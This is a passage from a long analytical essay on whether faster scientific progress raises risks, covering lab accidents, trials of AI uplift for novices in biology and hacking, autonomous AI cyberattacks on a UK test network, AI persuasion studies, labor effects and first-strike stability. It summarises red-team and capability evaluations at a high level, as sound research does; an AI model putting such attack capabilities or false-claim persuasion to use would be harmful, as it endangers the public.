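These accidents did far less harm than the worst laboratory escapes, but calculating an accident rate would also require the number of similar tests that ended safely. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 separate failures, because they took part in the same evaluation and communicated with one another.

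### Whether haste makes each experiment riskier

More research means more accidents if each experiment stays equally dangerous. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.003 releases per year from each high-security laboratory. At that rate, 14 laboratories together would have a release about once every 24 years. The number of laboratories at the highest safety level, biosafety level 4, grew from 38 in 2010–11 to 51 in 2023.

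It is much harder to tell whether faster work also raises the number of accidents per experiment. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the answer determines whether the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Measuring the effect would require records of how many experiments laboratories ran, how quickly they ran, and how many went wrong. No such records seem to exist for any dangerous field.

Some cases suggest that haste contributes to accidents. The Taiwanese researcher who caught SARS was in a hurry, and investigators found that people in his laboratory worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours. In 1955 the American government, under political pressure, licensed the polio vaccine within a day, and it was in wide use within two weeks. But investigators look for haste after an accident, and nobody counts the rushed experiments that ended well.

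Experience can also make research safer. In an early study of laboratory typhoid infections described by Blacksell and colleagues, 16 of the 23 with a known cause came from sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, a practice laboratories have since largely abandoned. An American survey published in 1951, which questioned about 5,000 laboratories directly, found 1,342 infections. Blacksell and colleagues found 309 worldwide for 2000–2021, but they relied on public reports, so the lower number does not prove that laboratories became safer.

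Speed could raise the risk per experiment even if nobody became careless, because people take time to notice and correct a fault. Suppose a laboratory plans 1,000 experiments, a hidden fault causes an accident in one of every 100, and staff need three months to find and repair it. At 100 experiments a month, they run 300 before the repair and can expect three accidents. At 1,000 a month, they finish all 1,000 before anyone finds the fault and can expect ten.

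The AI incidents fit this pattern. OpenAI needed about a week to connect the attack with its own test, and Anthropic disclosed its first break-in about three months after it happened. A company that runs tests much faster will repeat more of its mistakes before it notices them, unless it also detects them faster.

Automation may make biology safer. A robot cannot catch a disease from the sample it handles, and it does not get tired during a 14-hour shift. Robots would do less to prevent leaking drains or mislabelled vials, and they would let a laboratory handle many more samples. Laboratories that already run thousands of automated experiments could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many they run and how many go wrong.

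## How far new knowledge helps people who mean harm

Misuse, unlike a laboratory accident, requires someone who wants to cause harm. Such people are rare, so the danger depends heavily on how many of them are able to cause harm.

### Able, willing and successful

The number of successful attacks to expect in a year is roughly

*N* × *w* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people able to attempt a particular kind of attack, *w* is the share of them willing to try in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that one able person in a million is willing and one attempt in ten succeeds:

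| People able | Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 |

If one in a million people able to carry out an attack attempts one each year, 10,000 able people would be expected to make one attempt a century, and 100 million would be expected to make about two a week. Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability is the case where 100 million people are able to attack and the weapon can destroy a city.

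Discovery mostly changes *N* and *s*. In software, one person's skill can pass to others in full. For example, the people behind the 2017 WannaCry attack used a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency had written to exploit a Windows flaw it had found.

The formula is too simple because it treats ability and willingness as unrelated. Learning biology takes years of study among colleagues who might notice something wrong, so trained people may be less inclined to mass murder than the average person. But the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the letters that killed five people in 2001.

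Difficulty may also deter people from trying. One in a million of everyone alive is about 8,000 people, and nowhere near that many try to start an epidemic each year. Perhaps far fewer want to, or perhaps most people who want to kill strangers choose guns, vehicles or explosives because those are within their reach. If the second explanation is right, making biology easier would raise *w* as well as *N*, and the table understates the effect of discovery.

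### Novices in a real laboratory

Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement that a new tool brings to a harmful or dual-use task. The best evidence on uplift in laboratory work comes from Active Site, an American nonprofit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' usual safety filters.

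Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and they had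 a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

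The participants also had an easier job than an attacker, who would have to set up a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month found almost the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. Their accuracy was a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate because they use a ratio of odds.

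One of the eight tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best model alone outscored 94% of expert virologists. On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, apparently because novices did not know when to trust them.

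The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI also gave novices no advantage on one long design problem, where they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Everyone working on that problem received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding the right information. However, the result on the design problem is less reliable because the instructions contained a mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

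About 90% of the participants who had access to AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and companies have tightened their restrictions since.

### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a model's score on it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A laboratory project has many steps, and failing at one can ruin it. Suppose a project takes ten decisions and ten pieces of manual work, and a novice gets each right 90% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A perfect adviser who prevented every wrong decision would raise it to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a novice who could get full marks on a written test with the adviser's help would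 still fail the project about two times in three.

A test also gives people a well-posed question, whereas Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in the laboratory did not know what to ask and could not recognise a bad answer. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

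But bad decisions, often based on bad advice from the models, explain many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the trial. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 29 went on to use both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

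Some of those who chose wrongly would presumably have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. The finding still matters because advice is the part that better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Automation could also reduce the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks done on a computer, leading models matched or exceeded experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A robot doesn't need practice, but its owner can check what customers ask it to make.

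Anthropic's own trials found a similar difference between laboratory work and planning. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Anthropic's model Claude helped. In a later exercise, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out helping people with a basic scientific education, and added stronger protections. Making a weapon still takes much more than a better plan, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these studies, concludes that AI may help much more with digital work than with laboratory work.

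### Genomes written by AI

Chatbots mostly help people use what biologists already know, but specialised models trained on DNA can produce new designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the about 300 designs they tested became working viruses that killed their target bacteria.

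This research was useful because phages could treat infections that resist antibiotics. It also went beyond what many experts had thought possible shortly before. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing AI tools could design single molecules but not a new virus, and that there was too little suitable data to train one that could. They added that anyone with a dangerous design would still have to make and test it.

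The phage work weakens the first conclusion but supports the last. The researchers started from a known phage with a tiny genome. About 19 in 20 of their designs failed, so they needed a good laboratory to find the ones that worked. A virus that spreads between people would also have to get past the human immune system, which is a much harder problem to solve on a computer.

For now this sort of tool adds little to *N*, because the people who can use it were mostly capable already. It could change how much damage a skilled team can do, but the formula leaves this out because it counts attacks without regard to their size. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited net effect on the risk and that models built for biology could change this, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. The same article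 describes requests about pathogens that Anthropic had received from abroad, apparently from state laboratories. Trials with novices don't measure how much AI helps users like these.

### Software, where the tool can do the whole job

Early evidence that AI helps people carry out computer attacks was weak, even though one might expect it to help there first, since these attacks need no laboratory materials or manual skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. For complete attacks, the differences between the two groups were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people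 with technical training. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI.

Trials of this kind measure what a person can do with an assistant, but within a year models were carrying out whole attacks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards did better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

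AISI then built a harder test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved the test the first time the institute used it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, both OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The newest model's median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

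The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

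If a model can do the whole job, *N* depends on how many people can get hold of such a model without its safeguards, rather than on how many have learned to hack. That is partly up to the companies that make these models. Someone who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can keep trying even if *s* is very low, while a failed biological project might waste a year. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

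### Aum Shinrikyo and the skills nobody writes down

History supports scepticism about biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995, had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and several members with scientific training. It released what it had made around Tokyo several times from 1990 onwards, but no one is confirmed to have fallen ill as a result. At least once, the strain its members had grown was harmless.

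In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that failures like this are normal. Laboratories depend on much tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through experience and find hard to put into words. Some of it belongs to teams rather than individuals, and a secret group cannot easily hire experienced people or ask outsiders what went wrong. Even states with large budgets have struggled for years to develop bioweapons.

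Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

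The laboratory trial supports them in part. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be difficult. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though the laboratory supplied everything they needed.

The argument from numbers also has a problem. At the 2022 rate, 20 years of American graduates would total about 2.6 million people. If basic skills were enough, and one in a million of these people were willing to try in any given year, the United States would have had two or three attempts a year for some time, but it has had far fewer. So either basic skills are not enough, or far fewer than one trained person in a million is willing to try. In the first case, AI could make a difference by supplying the missing knowledge. In the second, a large increase in ability would still produce few attacks.

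Aum's mistakes can also support either side. The sect grew a harmless strain and had no knowledgeable adviser who might have caught the mistake. But the mid-2025 models gave novices plenty of wrong advice about materials, and an attacker who believed it would also have failed.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. No biological attack that killed large numbers of people seems to have depended on AI's help, either. This is evidence that the present risk is low, but people have had capable models for only a few years, and an event that would happen once a century could easily not have happened yet.

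### Tools improve while trials age

Hong and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 and published their results in February 2026. By the end of the year those models were several generations old. According to METR (2026), the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. If models' biological abilities doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates their hacking abilities do, they would grow about sixfold in a year. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for laboratory work, and it may well be slower. Even so, a null result for one year's models is weak evidence about the next year's models.

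If this reply applies to every disappointing trial because each is out of date by the time it appears, no trial can count as evidence against the worry. Repeating the same trial regularly would solve this by showing the trend, even if each result is old. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. METR thinks researchers could now run one faster, and the cost is small compared with what AI companies spend on a single model.

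### What forecasters expect

Before the laboratory results came out, 77 forecasters predicted what share of novices would succeed with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who know much less about laboratories, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

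The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median for the outbreak would rise to 0.7%, roughly double their estimate before they knew the results. The risk would rise by less than the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because attackers need more than skill and because some outbreaks would be accidents.

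Forecasters who considered knowledge tests expected a larger effect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models have since met that particular condition or come close. The laboratory trial gives good reason to doubt that doing well on such a test multiplies the risk by five.

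GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a method much closer to the formula above, drawing on past attacks and expert judgement. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. So far, no trial has shown an increase in ability anywhere near that size.

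People reported almost $21 billion in losses from computer crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI advances slowly and $70 billion if it advances rapidly. Many respondents thought the main cause would be deception, such as faked voices and messages written for a particular victim. This kind of fraud requires no laboratory or technical skill, and far more people are willing to attempt it than want to start an epidemic.

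## Whether societies can absorb faster change

Whether new technology destabilises a society depends partly on how long people have to adjust. Societies have often had decades, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, argues that they may soon have only years, because AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

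### A century of progress in a decade

The argument is that AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computation needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let the number of AI "researchers" of a given ability grow 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference while AI systems can do only a small part of a researcher's job, but once they can do nearly all of it, they would soon far outnumber human researchers.

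Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and those working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for both problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that producing a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. A rough check gives a similar answer. A workforce that grows 4% a year does about 1,250 times this year's research over a century, and one that doubles every year does roughly as much in a decade.

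The conservative scenario far exceeds this. It assumes that AI matches human researchers just as companies become unable to train larger models, and that other improvements slow by about 30%. Research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, that growth would be about a thousand times what is needed.

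The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because extra thinking cannot always replace experiments. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting for results that nobody can hurry can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest, and one that spends half its time waiting can go at most twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, run more of them in parallel and replace some with simulations.

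The smallest gains are expected in fields such as drug development and high-energy physics. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and the Large Hadron Collider produced its first collisions in 2009, 15 years after its approval. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology should speed up most, and OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 fit that pattern.

By "a century in a decade", MacAskill and Moorhouse mean an average across fields, which they say could hold even if medicine made no progress at all. People might then get a flood of new software and designs without the cures that would make the disruption easier to accept.

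### The twentieth century in ten years

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

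Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks."

Faster technological change is dangerous if people don't also think, argue and vote faster. If all of these sped up tenfold, the same history would take a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare speeding up technology alone to living through a century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

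Institutions have fixed timetables too. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its main advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason for the delay was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice.

The covid-19 pandemic showed that institutions can act quickly. The United States enacted a $2.2 trillion relief law 16 days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Regulators authorised vaccines within a year, although vaccine development had usually taken many years. Those decisions dealt with one obvious emergency. Acting as quickly on several unfamiliar problems at once would be much harder, especially if people disagreed about whether they were problems.

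AI advisers might help governments keep up, but officials would still have to understand the advice and take responsibility for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare before fast progress starts, because some challenges may arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

### When output outruns wages

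British industrialisation shows how long a country can grow richer before most of its workers do. In "Engels' Pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares output per worker with real wages, meaning wages after inflation:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen argues that new machinery raised the return on capital, so a growing share of income went to capital owners, who invested much of their profit. Once the country had built up enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise with output. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, finds faster wage growth in the early period, so the pause may have been less severe than Allen estimates.

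Workers as a group eventually gained a great deal, but someone who started work in 1780 did not live to see the gains. Some trades did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings, for example, fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century as their trade became overcrowded and power looms replaced them.

Faster change might shorten such a pause, if investment speeds up too, but it would give people less time to move to other work. Suppose the workers in a disappearing trade have 40-year careers, and equal numbers retire each year. If the trade disappears over 40 years, employers can stop hiring and every current worker can stay until retirement. If it disappears over ten years, only a quarter of the workers will have retired, and the rest must find other work in mid-career.

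The recovery after 1840 might not happen again either. Machines then needed people to run them, so more machines meant more demand for workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if AI and robots could replace nearly all human labour, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it.

### Young workers and AI

The clearest sign of trouble so far is in the hiring of beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 /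 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. One possible reason is that AI is good at the textbook knowledge that beginners bring to a job and worse at what people learn through experience.

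Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all age groups, compared with 6% overall.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the US government's household survey. The rate was 7.3% in the summer of 2026. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), it had been as low as 6.3% in 2022 and as high as 7.8% in 2024. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

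Both findings can be true because they measure different things. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. In that case the economy has absorbed the change, though the graduate's pay and career may suffer. The household survey also includes relatively few people in each narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect.

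Workers without a degree may be more at risk than graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that in occupations exposed to AI, the number of workers without a degree fell while the number of graduates rose.

Whether AI caused the drop in hiring is less clear. The economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. He suspects that remote work is the cause, because it makes beginners harder to train. Fairlie and Wu also find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher among graduates in occupations that allow remote work.

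Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for remote work and leave out technology companies. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

The evidence suggests fewer openings for beginners in some occupations, perhaps partly because of AI, but not mass unemployment. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on graduates to be visible, so later graduates could still fare worse.

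### Why a safe first strike is dangerous

New weapons can lead to a war that neither side wants. Suppose two rival states both prefer peace. If one of them is attacked first, it loses 100 units of whatever it values. If it attacks first, it loses *F*, mostly through retaliation. A government that thinks its rival will attack with probability *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and *F* by attacking, so attacking looks better when

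*p* > *F* / 100

When both sides have missiles hidden on submarines, retaliation would be devastating, and *F* might be 95. A government would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming before it struck first. Now suppose, as in Bostrom's type 2a, that a new sensor can locate most of the submarines, and *F* falls to 20. A 20% suspicion is then enough. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to fear an attack and becomes readier to strike first. That makes the original suspicion more reasonable. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

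Whether or not the sensor works, it is enough for one government to believe that it does, or to believe that the other government thinks so.

Even a defensive technology can give a rival a reason to strike first. A state with an effective missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival might want to strike before the shield is ready. The United States and the Soviet Union took this danger seriously enough to sign a 1972 treaty limiting their missile defences.

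Clarke and Whittlestone describe several ways AI could make a first strike more tempting. It could help find hidden launchers, disable an enemy's command systems or make it unclear who had attacked. Military AI that depended on a few data centres would also be easy to destroy, so its owner might feel pressure to use it before losing it.

Fast discovery can make small leads matter more. At the ordinary pace of research, a country six months behind its rival lacks half a year of progress. If research goes ten times as fast, the same six-month gap equals five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

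History suggests that the temptation to attack a rival before it grows stronger is real, but that governments can resist it. Before the First World War, German generals expected Russia to become much stronger by about 1917, and some preferred to fight before then. Many historians think this made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some prominent Americans, including von Neumann, favoured doing so.

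### Late rules and concentrated power

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Legislators added rules for these models, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements due to apply later. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the same 40 months of lawmaking would see as much change as more than 30 years at the old pace.

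A delay in making rules is easier to correct if nobody has used it to gain lasting power. One check on power is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that loyal automated soldiers, police and officials would remove this check. They also think a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by securing scarce materials, patents and favourable regulations before others caught up.

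Persuasion is another source of power that has depended on the cooperation of many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

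The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues in advance and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

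AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

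In the fourth experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

But most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

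One conversation gives no one much lasting control over opinion. The greater concern is that a campaign could hold millions of conversations, repeatedly, without hiring huge numbers of canvassers. The companies that supply the AI might gain even more power than the campaigns, since they can decide which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The outcome depends partly on who gets access to the technology. Ordinary voters may also be harder to reach than people who agree to a paid 14-minute conversation.

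### Discovery is not adoption

The best reason to expect societies to cope is that people adopt inventions slowly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use it. The last step often requires new skills, rules and ways of organising work, which better AI does not automatically provide. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

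People who argue that societies absorb new technology slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Replacing a steam engine with one large motor saved little. Factories gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, and that took until the 1920s.

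The US Census Bureau's business survey suggests that AI is also spreading gradually. About 18% of American firms reported using it in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it by early 2031. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* gives the share in September 2023 as 3.7%, although the survey asked a narrower question then.

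The share of firms using AI understates how much people use it, because most firms are small and each firm counts once, however many of its employees use AI. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite find that close to half of American workers have adopted AI. Firms that already use AI may also use it much more in future. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that median monthly spending on AI per employee has doubled since the end of 2025.

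Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives good reason not to fear that a decade of extraordinary discovery would transform every workplace within the same decade. Employers would have to rebuild their businesses to use all the discoveries, and many would still be adopting inventions from the first few years when the decade ended.

### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption is much less reassuring when a single government or group can do the damage:

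| Harm | Who has to adopt the technology | Protection from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs or wages | Many employers | Strong |
| Small harms that add up, as in Bostrom's type 2b | Millions of people or firms | Strong |
| Mass persuasion | One campaign or AI company, with a large audience | Moderate, since it still has to reach people and hold their attention |
| Automated army or police force | One government | Weak once the force exists |
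| Weapon that makes a first strike look safe | One government | Weak once the weapon exists |
| Engineered pathogen | One group | Almost none |

Armies can be slow to adopt technology too. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines did not declare it ready for combat until 2015. But a government that feels threatened can move much faster. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap.

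MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a more extreme case, in which one large aircraft hangar holds an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth. Nobody has built anything like it. Making billions of drones would take a lot of industrial capacity, but the rest of the economy would not have to adopt the technology first.

Slow adoption can increase some dangers, because it also delays vaccines and clean indoor air. A lag like the 54 years Clancy estimates would give workers time to change jobs, but it could leave most of the world without protection from a new disease.

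## How much present and future lives should count

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how fast to develop a technology, because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose everyone accepts that a new technology has a 5% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make people much richer and double their lifespans. Whether to go ahead depends on how much the extra income is worth, whether people not yet born count, and who has the right to take such a risk for others.

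### How fast extra income loses value

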